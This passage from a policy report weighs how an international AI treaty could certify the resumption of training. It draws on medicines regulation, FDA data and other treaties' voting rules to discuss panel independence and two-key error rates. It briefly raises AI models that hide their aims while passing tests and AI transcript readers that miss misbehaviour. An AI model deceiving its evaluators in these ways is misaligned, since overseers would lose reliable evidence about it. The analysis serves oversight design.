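With new advisers, the CHMP again came out against Syfovre and Translarna, so replacing the experts delayed the final answer without changing it. Two cases cannot show that conflicts of interest make no difference. D & A Pharma gained little from winning its case. In June 2026, eight years after the company's application, the European Medicines Agency still said on its *Hopveus* page that it was "taking the necessary steps" to implement the judgment.

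Under an AI treaty, an expert's conflict of interest would have to be found before a developer used the panel's certificate. If a tribunal annulled the certificate afterwards, the model would already exist. States and applicants should have a short period to challenge an expert before the panel starts work. After that, they should lose the right to object to interests the expert had declared.

#### Stricter rules and fewer experts

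The European Medicines Agency (EMA) tightened its policy on competing interests from 1 May 2025. An expert with a current interest in a product may no longer help assess it or other products for the same condition. People who worked for a drug company, advised one or ran its trials must wait three years. The same rules apply to experts who attend a single meeting (European Medicines Agency's *Handling competing interests*). The agency can still question people with conflicts as expert witnesses.

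BioMed Alliance (2024), which represents medical societies, warns that the changes could make highly qualified experts harder to find. EFA, a European patients' federation, objects that patients may lose their place because they once advised a company on what patients need. Prescrire International's *Management of conflicts of interest at the EMA* (2025) rejects the idea that good advice and independence conflict. Both sides may be right about different diseases, since there are plenty of heart specialists, but a rare disorder may have only a few experts, most of whom have worked on a trial.

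### The two official panels on AI

| | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|
| **Members** | 40 | 60 |
| **Who selects them** | Member states, from the Secretary-General's shortlist | European Commission, after a public call |
| **Geography** | Experts from every region | At least four fifths from the European Economic Area |
| **Ties to AI developers** | Four members work mainly for big American technology companies | No current job or contract with a developer that could affect independence |
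| **Members' declared interests** | Not published as of July 2026 | Published |
| **Powers** | Publishes yearly reports and shorter briefs | Advises regulators, asks for information, issues alerts |

#### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with a mandate meant to be scientific, not political. Its chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The panel summarises existing research and does not test models. Governments could not agree on detailed procedures, so the chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write the rules themselves, Oweke notes.

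The UN Scientific Panel on AI released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the preliminary report names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions. The preliminary report also states that "no member endorses every point" but does not identify who disagreed about what. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture. Dignum, who served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, is not an opponent of the project.

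Even a well-run panel would have trouble influencing negotiations. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister complain that the scientists and diplomats have no structured way to talk to each other.

#### The EU panel and its alerts

The EU panel helps enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Commission appointed its members on 1 June 2026 to renewable two-year terms, and they chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. In October they held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models do, and self-improving AI (European Commission).

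The EU scientific panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a general-purpose AI model may pose a serious risk in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires each alert to have written reasons and the support of a majority of all members, which is thirty-one votes on a full panel. The alert goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Within two weeks of receiving a complete alert, the office must decide whether to close the matter or act on it, for example by demanding documents or evaluating the model.

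The panel can therefore use an alert only to advise more caution. It can tell the AI Office that a model looks dangerous, but it has no procedure for finding that a model is safe enough to train, and developers don't have to wait for its approval. The UN panel is even less able to certify a model, because it has no agreed conditions to apply, no applications to judge and no right to inspect models. Either body would need a new legal mandate to become a technical panel, and governments would probably want to reconsider who sits on it.

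### Experts who have worked for developers

Finding independent experts on AI is more like finding them for a rare disease than for heart disease. Much of the research on the most capable models happens inside a few companies, and outsiders often depend on those companies for money, computing power or access. Bengio sits on both official panels, which suggests that governments trust only a small pool of people.

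The EU panel bars current employees of developers but sets no waiting period for former ones. Miles Brundage, one of its two American members, worked at OpenAI until October 2024. Under a three-year rule like the EMA's, he could not have joined until October 2027. Among former employees, such a rule would currently admit only those who left a developer by December 2023, nine months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. A panel chosen this way would be more independent but might not know how developers now train their models.

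Expert witnesses are a better way to get current knowledge. The panel could question a developer's engineers for as long as it liked, then discuss the answers without them. The panel would also need a rule for universities. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a university hospital does not count as a drug company just because a small unit of it makes medicines, Global Compliance News reports. An AI treaty could similarly admit a professor whose university has a contract with a developer, unless the professor's own laboratory depends on it.

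In the Hopveus case, a rival could profit from a refusal. Conflicts of interest on an AI panel would more often favor approval, because a higher training limit would apply to every company and employees of most developers would gain from a certificate. A company that was behind might still prefer a delay. Experts also have interests that no financial declaration reveals. Someone who has campaigned for a pause for ten years has a reputation at stake, as does someone who has promised that alignment is nearly solved. One response to the EMA's consultation objected that the agency's declarations did not cover scientific bias. Excluding everyone with a strong opinion would leave very few people who had thought about the subject, so it makes more sense to balance these views on the panel.

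### Secret models and the balance between the United States and China

The experts will also need information that companies and governments want to keep secret. On the EU panel, a third of the members must support a request for a developer's documents. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and it can still refuse access for security reasons. These limits are tolerable for an advisory body, but a panel that certifies should be able to refuse a certificate whenever the applicant withholds evidence, so that the developer bears the consequences of secrecy rather than everybody else.

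The MIRI draft gives its technical body something close to this. Developers of the training runs it allows above 10²² FLOP must show the body's staff all their code and data, under supervision and with a record of who looked at what. If they don't, the body can deny the run. Inspectors may not take data out of the building, which matters when a Chinese expert is reading an American company's code or the reverse.

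Nationality is an imperfect guide to whose interests an expert will serve. The EU panel has two Americans and one Chinese member, Zhijing Jin, who teaches at the University of Toronto. Washington and Beijing would still insist on some balance. A treaty could adapt the method from the EU's agreement with South Korea and draw five experts from an American list, five from a Chinese list and five from a list that both accept. If a certificate needed eleven of the fifteen votes, it would need at least one from each group. Neither government could then block it through its own nominees unless all five refused to support it. The drawbacks are that any five members could block a certificate and that other countries might resent having only a third of the seats.

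### When AI systems do the reading

A panel would almost certainly need AI to help it assess AI systems. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials. At five minutes per transcript, one person would need 2,500 hours to read them all, which is well over a year of full-time work.

If the panel used the applicant's model to read the transcripts, it might miss the same things the developer missed. A rival's model would be less likely to share its weaknesses, but the applicant could fairly ask who controls it. The panel should run several models from different countries on its own computers and have people reread a random sample of the transcripts.

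The panel could also measure how much the AI readers miss. Suppose it mixed 300 transcripts of known misbehaviour into the ones an AI reads. If the AI caught all 300, the panel could be 95% confident that the AI missed fewer than about 1% of similar cases. The estimate would cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that people had thought to include, and they can't include a deception that humans have never recognised. A person should therefore have to sign every finding and be able to explain it without relying on the AI's verdict.

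### The MIRI draft's Director-General

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Director-General proposes a higher limit, and two governments can veto it. The same two governments appoint the Director-General to a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall the appointee. They also set and pay for the technical body's budget.

There is a case for letting the two governments recall the Director-General, because neither would readily let someone it could not remove inspect its most valuable companies. Recall appears to need both governments' consent, so neither could dismiss a Director-General alone for an unwelcome finding.

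But either government could get much the same result by waiting. A second term also seems to require both governments' consent, so a Director-General who wanted one would have to avoid annoying either. The draft doesn't specify who would run the technical body if they couldn't agree on a successor.

Governments have used this kind of power to remove an official in the middle of a fixed term. José Bustani was the first head of the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. In April 2002, after a campaign by the United States, its members voted by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to remove him. An international tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get the job back.

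The MIRI draft's arrangement is reasonable for a manager who carries out the council's policy, but it would be a poor one for a certifier, because the two governments could replace the certifier whenever they both wanted to resume training. Negotiators could leave the Director-General in charge of inspections and give certification to a separate panel that the council cannot remove.

### Which safeguards work

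Fixed terms help most if members cannot be reappointed. In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a judge on the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, citing rulings he had taken part in. Members of the EU panel serve renewable two-year terms, so the Commission could decline to renew an inconvenient expert without giving a reason. For a certifying panel, a single term of six or seven years would be safer. A third of the members could leave every two years, and each could stay until a successor arrived so that no government could empty the panel by delaying appointments.

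A treaty should also allow experts to be removed only for misconduct, and only after a tribunal hearing. The Bustani case suggests that the tribunal has to rule before the expert leaves, because a later ruling can compensate the expert but can't protect their independence.

The case for publishing dissents rests more on common sense than on evidence. The member states deadlocked over lecanemab even after the CHMP had settled its own split, so that dispute doesn't show whether dissents influence a vote. States should at least see the disagreement before they vote, and the public shouldn't have to wait until afterwards, as it does with medicines. Naming the dissenters could expose them to pressure at home. The panel could publish the vote count and every member's reasoning without names, though colleagues in a group of fifteen might still guess who wrote what.

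Governments will also want to comment on the certificate's text. They approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line, which Oweke reports has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed letting a separate council review the UN AI panel's annual report and add footnotes. The same rule would suit the certificate, because states could record their objections without rewriting the finding.

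Funding is harder to arrange. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to rely on pooled contributions, so that nobody can link one government's donation to a particular report. A certifying panel would need more protection, such as a budget fixed for its whole term and paid in advance. But financial pressure can also help. After audits found that the EMA was not enforcing its own rules on conflicts of interest, the European Parliament refused to sign off its accounts for 2009 and 2010, and the agency tightened the rules in 2012. According to Prescrire International, it relaxed them again two years later. An AI panel with a guaranteed budget would therefore still need outside auditors who could publish their findings, even if they could not cut its funding.

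## How much protection does a second key add?

Even a well-chosen panel will sometimes certify a request it should have refused. A two-key design relies on the vote to catch some of these mistakes. The vote will catch more of them if the states make different mistakes from the panel, and this matters more than how strict the states are.

### Two checks in a row

The basic arithmetic comes from an economics paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz 1984, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986), which compares two ways of organising people who sometimes misjudge projects. In a "hierarchy", one office forwards the projects it likes to a second, and a project goes ahead only if both accept it. In a "polyarchy", either of two firms can take up a project alone, so a project that one rejects gets another chance.

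Suppose two evaluators each independently accept a project with probability *p*. A hierarchy, which requires both to accept, approves the project with probability *p*². A polyarchy, which requires only one, approves it with probability *p*(2 − *p*). If each evaluator accepts 80% of good projects and 10% of bad ones, the hierarchy approves 64% of good projects and 1% of bad ones, while the polyarchy approves 96% of good projects and 19% of bad ones.

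A two-key design is a hierarchy in which the two evaluators differ. When the resumption conditions do not hold, let *a* be the chance that the panel certifies anyway, and *b* the chance that the states then approve. The chance of a false resumption is

F = *a* × *b*

When the conditions do hold, let *c* be the chance that the panel certifies and *d* the chance that the states then approve. The chance of a false hold is

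H = 1 − *c* × *d*

Nobody has measured these four rates for AI, so the values here are illustrative. Suppose the panel certifies 10% of unsound requests and the states, judging independently, approve 30% of those. The second key then cuts the share of unsound requests that get through from 10% to 3%. If the panel certifies 80% of sound requests and the states approve 70% of those, the second key also cuts the share of sound requests that get through from 80% to 56%.

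If the states approve 95% of whatever the panel certifies, the rate of false resumptions is 9.5%, and the vote adds almost no protection. The table also includes a case where states approve only 30% of certified requests, for reasons unrelated to whether the conditions hold. Its last column assumes that half of all requests are sound.

| Who decides | Unsound requests approved | Sound requests held | Share of approvals that are sound |
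|---|---|---|---|
| Panel alone | 10% | 20% | 89% |
| Panel, then states judging independently | 3% | 44% | 95% |
| Panel, then states approving 95% of certificates | 9.5% | 24% | 89% |
| Panel, then states approving 30% of certificates regardless of safety | 3% | 76% | 89% |

The last row has the same low rate of false resumptions as independent judgement, but only because so few resumptions are approved. One approval in nine is still a mistake, the same as with the panel alone. The whaling commission came close to this case, since many of its members would have voted no however many whales the scientists counted.

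#### Whether the trade is worth it

In the independent case, the vote prevents seven false resumptions per hundred unsound requests and adds twenty-four false holds per hundred sound ones. If the two kinds of request are equally common, the vote is worth having when a false resumption is at least 3.4 times as bad as a false hold. If nine requests in ten are sound, a false resumption has to be about 31 times as bad. Anyone who thinks a false resumption could end in a catastrophe will accept either ratio.

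Sah and Stiglitz similarly found that larger losses from bad projects favour a hierarchy when all bad projects are equally bad. When projects vary more, they thought polyarchies would usually do better in business, partly because evaluators are more likely to reject the worst projects. That assumption is shaky for AI, because a model that is good at hiding its aims might be the most dangerous and also have the best test results.

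Their paper also argues that if inventors gain only when somebody accepts their project, a hierarchy gives them more reason to produce good ones. In the example, a sound request is eight times as likely to succeed as an unsound one under the panel alone, and about nineteen times as likely when independent states vote too. The second vote would therefore give developers a stronger incentive to do real safety work, unless the 44% chance of refusal deterred them from applying.

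### What the states would have to know

The 3% figure assumes that the states' mistakes are unrelated to the panel's, which is hard to ensure when both read the same file. A developer that selected its results as Chubu Electric did could fool both the panel and forty governments.

Suppose half of the panel's wrong certificates come from hidden flaws in the evidence, and the states approve 95% of those. The other half come from errors in the panel's reasoning, and the states approve only 30% of those. The rate of false resumptions is then about 6%, so the vote provides little more than half the protection it would under the independent model.

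The states would need information of their own to do better. A national AI institute could run different tests, or an intelligence service might know that thieves had already copied an earlier model. Governments without these resources would probably follow the panel or a powerful ally, so forty votes could reflect only two or three separate judgements.

### How the FDA treats its advisers' votes

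The best data on how closely a second decider follows the first come from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a medicine in the US. For some decisions, the FDA asks a committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence and hold an advisory vote.

The FDA's own scientists review the trial data, so its record shows how one group of experts treats another group's vote. A council of diplomats might defer more, because few of them could find a flaw in the panel's work, or less, because they have other interests to protect.

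*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which FDA advisory committees voted. The FDA's decision differed from the committee's recommendation 22% of the time. In three quarters of these disagreements, the FDA was stricter than its advisers. It was more likely to disagree when the committee was split, but media coverage and members' conflicts of interest made no detectable difference.

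Later studies found somewhat less disagreement. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found disagreement of about 15% across 88 meetings on drugs, counting what the FDA did within twelve months. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) found disagreement in 12% of 298 votes on drugs from 2010 to 2021, counting what the agency had done by November 2022.

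Daval and colleagues also found the opposite direction. In 20 of the 25 disagreements over new drugs, the FDA had approved a drug that its advisers voted against. The two results are compatible, because Zhang and colleagues followed each case for only a year. Daval and colleagues counted at both points:

| Committee's vote on a new drug | Approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
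| **In favour** | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| **Against** | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The later totals are smaller because they leave out votes that a second vote replaced. After one year there were thirty disagreements, and the FDA was the stricter side in twenty-two (73%), close to the earlier study's figure. Most of these refusals only delayed approval. When the agency approved drugs that its committees had opposed, the median wait was 700 days, compared with 74 after a favourable vote.

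New evidence had sometimes appeared by then, so not every late approval overruled the committee. But the FDA rarely asked the committee to reconsider. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review, attributes this to a wish to avoid outside scrutiny before controversial reversals. That may be true, but vote counts can't establish a motive. Under a strict two-key design, the panel would have to issue a new certificate before anyone could use the new evidence to restart training.

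#### What a 97% approval rate can show

The FDA eventually approved 97% of the drugs its committees favoured, and the European Commission follows its medicines experts even more often. Rates this high could mean that the second vote adds almost nothing, but they could also mean that the experts are usually right. In the example, eight out of nine certificates are correct, so even a perfect second judge would approve 89% of them. If the panel were right 97% of the time, a perfect judge would approve 97%.

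A high rate of agreement between the FDA and its advisers is possible with careful checking or with none. Daval and colleagues suggest that the advisers may persuade the agency, that they may predict what it already plans to do, or that the agency may organise the committee to get the answer it wants. The FDA also chooses which drugs to refer. Its drug committees held 50 meetings in 2012 but 18 a year in 2020 and 2021.

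What happened to the approved drugs would be a better test than the rate of agreement. If the FDA refused the drugs that later proved harmful, its check worked. Nobody could run this test on a refused AI training run, because the model would not exist.

### What repeated requests do to a low error rate

A 3% risk of false resumption applies to a single request. If developers make ten independent requests while the conditions remain unmet, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. With the panel alone, it would be 65%. The requests can come from different companies, because one approval would raise the limit for everybody.

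Real attempts would not be independent. A panel that found a serious flaw the first time would look for it again, and if the developer had not fixed it, ten attempts might be hardly more dangerous than one. But a developer also learns from each refusal which results the panel wants to see. It may fix the real problem, or only the part that the tests detect. If the chance of wrongful approval began at 3% and rose by one percentage point with each attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed would be 54%.

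Daval and colleagues found eight new drugs on which an FDA committee voted twice. Six had lost the first vote, and all six won the second. The FDA then approved all eight. The companies had probably returned with a stronger case, so these results do not show that persistence wears experts down. They do suggest that a refusal is rarely final once a committee agrees to vote again.

The FDA rejected Replimune's melanoma treatment twice before an advisory panel voted 10 to 3 that its trial results were interpretable and clinically meaningful (Carey, *Replimune’s RP-1 for melanoma wins over FDA adcom*). The agency approved the treatment on 6 August 2026. Gardner (2026, *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug*) credits physicians, patients and the agency's advisers with persuading it to reconsider. The approval relies on a trial without a comparison group, and a larger trial should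 show in late 2027 whether the agency was right to approve the treatment.

A second review can also uncover problems. Capricor, which makes a cell therapy for heart disease in people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, applied again for FDA approval after a rejection in 2025. A panel of outside experts decided that the company had not proved the treatment's benefits (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). In November 2026 the FDA rejected the therapy a second time and accused the company of "serious data integrity violations" (Wu, 2026, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*).

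#### Limits on reapplication

A treaty could make developers wait two years between attempts. Over a decade, that would allow five attempts instead of ten and cut the cumulative risk from 26% to 14%, if the waiting period covered every request for the same limit. If it applied to each company separately, five companies could still make twenty-five attempts in total.

The same limit would hurt developers with a sound case. The two keys block 44% of sound requests on the first attempt, but only 19% are blocked twice and 9% three times. A ban on second attempts would make many of these mistakes permanent, because reapplying is how developers get them corrected.

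States would do better to restrict what counts as a new request. They could require the developer to submit new evidence on the reasons for the last refusal, and the panel to read every earlier refusal, including those of other companies. This would make it harder for developers to keep trying until they got lucky, while still letting a developer that had solved the problem return quickly. States could also limit the total risk. To keep it at 3% over ten independent attempts, they would have to limit the risk of each attempt to about 0.3%, which would probably mean refusing many more sound requests.

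### The danger that each key relaxes

Panel members may worry less about issuing a doubtful certificate if they know that forty governments will vote after them, and governments may read the evidence less carefully once they see a certificate. Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone.

In the series model, the amount of loafing a two-key design can tolerate depends on how many wrong certificates the states approve. If states judge independently and approve 30% of wrong certificates, the two keys do worse than a careful panel alone only if the panel's error rate rises from 10% to over 33%. If the states approve 95% of certificates, an error rate above 10.5% is enough. A vote that rarely stops anything can therefore make a false resumption more likely if it makes the panel even slightly less careful.

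Evaluators can reasonably relax their standards when a second check follows, because two very strict checks would reject too many good projects. In one version of Sah and Stiglitz's model, evaluators choose their own standards, and those in a hierarchy set a lower bar than those in a polyarchy. The danger for an AI panel is that it might lower its bar because it expects a political vote to follow, and that vote might turn out to be a formality.

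#### Two experiments with rare targets

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested whether people put in less effort when they know someone else will check the same images. Participants searched 320 blurry pictures, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E. The pictures contained only 36 Es, along with 92 misleading Fs. Some people worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second member of a pair. A pair found a target if either member did, just as a two-key pause continues if either body finds a reason to refuse.

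In the first experiment, the partners could not see each other's marks. They searched about as long as people who worked alone, so they showed no sign of loafing. Single inspectors found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 65% that two independent inspectors should find. Pairs also raised more false alarms, the equivalent of false holds.

In the second experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. The marks were correct for three quarters of the pictures and then disappeared, as if the partner had stopped paying attention. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each picture, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, not significantly different from the time second inspectors spent. Pairs still found 67% of the targets in the final quarter, about twice as many as single inspectors.

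These results are fairly encouraging, but the participants had nothing else to do. In earlier experiments that Cymek describes, people handled several tasks at once, and second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's ratings did substantially less checking of their own. In one study of people monitoring an automated chemical plant, pairs checked no more of its decisions than individuals did. A foreign ministry dealing with a war and a trade dispute is more like these busy participants.

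#### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals often require two nurses to check high-risk medicines. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with a single check and 2.12 with double-checking, a reduction of 29%. If the second nurse had independently caught 70% of the first nurse's errors, as the states do in the example, the rate would have been about 0.9.

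The gap could mean that the first nurse was less careful, that the second nurse only glanced at the label, or that both misread the same prescription. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* notes that some second checks are independent while others only confirm what a colleague has just said, and that a signature on the form doesn't show which took place. According to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, a systematic review found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors, partly because most studies did not establish whether the checks were independent. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration* cites a review as showing that double-checking, as nurses practise it, is ineffective, but a lack of good studies is weak support for that conclusion.

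Studies of students searching for letters and nurses checking doses are weak evidence of how governments would vote on AI. Unlike the students and nurses, a state whose rival would benefit most from resuming training has a strong reason to look for flaws in the certificate.

### When the vote protects and when it only delays

A vote prevents false resumptions efficiently when the states can tell wrong certificates from correct ones better than chance. To do that, some states need their own evaluators, access to the applicant's model, and enough time to test it. A treaty could ask four or five national institutes to submit their assessments before the panel publishes its finding, so that they can't copy it. Cymek's pairs did about equally well whether or not they saw each other's marks, so the case for this rule depends mostly on the studies of busier people.

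The treaty's secretariat could also test the institutes' attention by occasionally sending them an application with a serious planted flaw and recording how many find it. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep baggage screeners alert. States could use the results to roughly estimate *b*, the chance that they approve an unsound request, without waiting for a real disaster.

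Without such information, the vote can reduce false resumptions only by blocking sound and unsound requests at the same rate. States may still want a vote for other reasons, such as fear of mass unemployment, but negotiators should not count refusals on those grounds as an extra safety check or let the panel lower its standard because of them.

They should also compare the vote with spending the same effort on the panel. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) weigh the gains from more extensive evaluation against its cost in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*. Suppose more staff and independent testing halved the panel's wrong certificates without causing it to refuse more sound requests. The panel alone would then approve 5% of unsound requests and hold 20% of sound ones. A vote by states that judge independently would still allow fewer false resumptions, at 3%, but would more than double the false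 holds. If the states merely approved 95% of certificates, the better panel would provide nearly all of the protection.

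## How should a treaty settle a disagreement between the keys?

The panel and the states will sometimes disagree, however carefully a treaty divides the work between them. The panel may issue a certificate that the states reject, or refuse one when most states want to resume training. Negotiators have written exact voting rules for similar disputes over seabed mining, trade, chemical weapons and nuclear tests. These rules differ most in what happens when neither side gets enough votes.

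### Voting rules in four treaties

The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor outside national waters. A company that wants to explore or mine there needs a sponsoring state and a plan. A body of experts, the Legal and Technical Commission, reviews the plan, and then the Authority's Council of 36 states decides. The *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* requires the Council to approve any plan the experts recommend unless two thirds of the members voting reject it, including a majority in each of four chambers (groups of states such as the largest investors in seabed mining). If the Council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

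Three of the chambers have only four members each. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2023), an American nonprofit, points out that two votes in one of them are enough to save a plan. The plan would survive even if the other 34 states all voted to reject it.

According to the negotiating record that Pew quotes, governments wanted this rule, extreme as it looks, to ensure that the Council could not turn away applicants whom the experts had found qualified. The Council would write the rules, the experts would apply them, and the Council would normally confirm the result.

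The International Seabed Authority recorded that in 2014 its Council approved all seven exploration plans before it, as the experts had recommended. By July 2026 the Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). Nobody has tested the rule on a plan for commercial mining, because the members have not finished the regulations for it.

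Blocking an expert report is harder still at the World Trade Organization. When a panel rules on a trade dispute, the members adopt its report unless every member present agrees to reject it or one side appeals. Rejection would need the winner's agreement, and the members have never rejected a report this way. Before 1995 the loser could block a report alone. A losing government can now keep a report from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which still has too few judges to hear a case. Indonesia did this in 2022, after losing to the European Union in a dispute over Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore.

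*Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council (31 of its 41 members) vote within twelve hours to stop it. The Council may stop it only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

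No government appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the drafters made the procedure almost impossible to block. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018, after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, instead of launching airstrikes.

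The nuclear test ban treaty has the opposite default. An inspection begins only if at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members vote for it within 96 hours. *Article IV – Verification*, an American commentary on the treaty, describes a long dispute over this rule. "Red-light" states wanted inspections to proceed unless the council voted to stop them, while "green-light" states wanted to require a vote in favour, in some cases by two thirds. The 30-vote threshold is midway between a simple majority (26) and two thirds (34). The council has never used the rule, because the treaty is not in force.

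| Decision | Votes needed | If the votes fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a seabed plan the experts recommend | Two thirds of votes and a majority in every chamber | The plan is approved |
| Reject a trade panel's report | Every member present | The report takes effect, unless one side appeals |
| Stop a chemical weapons inspection | 31 of 41 | The inspection goes ahead |
| Begin a nuclear test inspection | 30 of 51 | No inspection |

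### What different majorities do

Suppose a certificate is sound and each state independently approves it with probability 0.9. If two states must both agree, as the United States and China would in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the certificate passes 0.9² = 81% of the time. If ten states must all agree, it passes about 35% of the time, and if forty must agree, 1.5%. A sound certificate can fail to pass this often even when no state is hostile to AI or unreasonable, because under unanimity a single mistaken rejection blocks it.

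The table adds an unsound certificate, which each state approves half the time, no better than tossing a coin.

| Votes needed to approve | Sound certificate passes | Unsound certificate passes |
|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 | 81% | 25% |
| All of 10 | 35% | 0.1% |
| 7 of 10 | 99% | 17% |
| All of 40 | 1.5% | Almost never |
| 27 of 40 | Over 99.9% | 1.9% |

A two-thirds vote among forty states is better than two countries with a veto each, both at approving sound certificates and at rejecting unsound ones. But this depends on the forty states judging independently. If they follow three leaders, and any two of those leaders have enough followers to pass a vote, the council approves 97% of sound certificates and 50% of unsound ones. A large council is then hardly better than a small one at catching mistakes.

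It matters just as much whether the states need the majority to approve a certificate or to block it. In the last row, an unsound certificate passes 1.9% of the time. If the same forty states instead needed 27 votes to block it, it would pass 98% of the time. If all forty had to object, as at the World Trade Organization, their chance of stopping it would be about one in a trillion.

### When the states reject a certificate

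The simplest rule lets the states reject a certificate without explanation. If approval needs 27 of 40 votes, any 14 states can keep training halted. Even a government with no view on the evidence can then trade its vote for chips, loans or support on another matter. If approval must be unanimous, the last holdout can demand almost anything. Under a two-thirds rule, each state can demand less because supporters can seek another state's vote instead.

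The conditions for resuming training can create a similar problem before anyone votes. For example, the treaty might require members to set up a global AI project first. Finke warns that if a particular country had to take part, that country would have considerable influence over how long the restrictions lasted.

#### Giving reasons

A duty to explain a rejection would make some of this bargaining more awkward. The seabed negotiators came close to such a duty. The International Seabed Authority's *Co Facilitators Briefing Note* (2023) records broad agreement that the Council could reject a mining application even if the mining rules were not ready. But some delegations insisted that the Council must act in good faith and reject an application only for failing to meet the legal criteria.

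Giving reasons is harder for a council than for a single official. Suppose fourteen states vote no: five doubt the safety evidence, five fear unemployment and four want their own developers to catch up. No reason has a majority even among the opponents. A treaty could instead ask each state to explain its own vote, and the panel could answer any scientific objections in public.

The duty to give reasons helps the applicant and anyone with the power to review those reasons. Governments could still abuse it by citing unemployment when they really wanted a payment. The company behind Orphacol won its case because a court could cancel the Commission's refusal. Without such a reviewer, the duty relies mostly on governments wanting to avoid embarrassment.

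#### Sending the certificate back

States that doubt the finding could return it to the panel, but only with a deadline. Under the seabed agreement, if the Authority's full Assembly does not accept a recommendation from the Council, the matter goes back to the Council for reconsideration with no time limit. The test ban treaty is much stricter. It gives its council 72 hours to decide whether inspectors may drill for samples or stay longer, according to the text published by the CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force.

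An AI panel would need weeks rather than hours to answer. The treaty could allow each certificate to be returned to the panel once and give the panel 45 days to answer. If the panel missed the deadline, the original certificate should go to a vote, because otherwise a few dissenting experts could defeat it by working slowly.

Opponents of resuming training gain the most from remittal, since it can delay a decision for a long time, as it did for Translarna. The test ban treaty allows its council to suspend a state's right to request inspections if the state makes a frivolous or abusive request. A similar penalty might deter governments from sending back certificates with questions the panel had already answered.

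#### Asking a second panel

A second group of experts could catch errors in the first group's reasoning. In the earlier example, a panel certified 10% of unsound requests and 80% of sound ones. If two such panels judged independently and both had to certify a request, 1% of unsound requests and 64% of sound ones would pass. The second panel would help much less if the developer had misled both with the same data.

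Whoever appoints the second panel gains power over the result. A government that could keep asking for new panels would have a good chance of finding one that refused. If each panel wrongly refuses 20% of sound requests, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five will wrongly refuse a given sound request. The treaty should therefore allow only one further opinion, and the states should still vote afterwards, because otherwise experts could lift the pause alone.

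#### Approving unless a majority objects

The seabed rule gives the most power to the applicant's allies, who need only a few votes to protect a favourable finding. It also encourages opponents to stop the experts from making such a finding.

This began to happen after 2021, when the island state of Nauru invoked a clause that gave the Council two years to finish the mining rules. If the Council missed the deadline, it would still have to consider a pending application. Some members feared that the experts would recommend a mine and that two votes in a small chamber could then force its approval. They proposed telling the experts to make no recommendation for or against a plan until the rules existed. Pew lists Brazil, France and Germany among the supporters, while China and Norway objected that this would weaken the experts' independence. In March 2023 the Council recorded that the experts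 did not have to recommend either approval or rejection.

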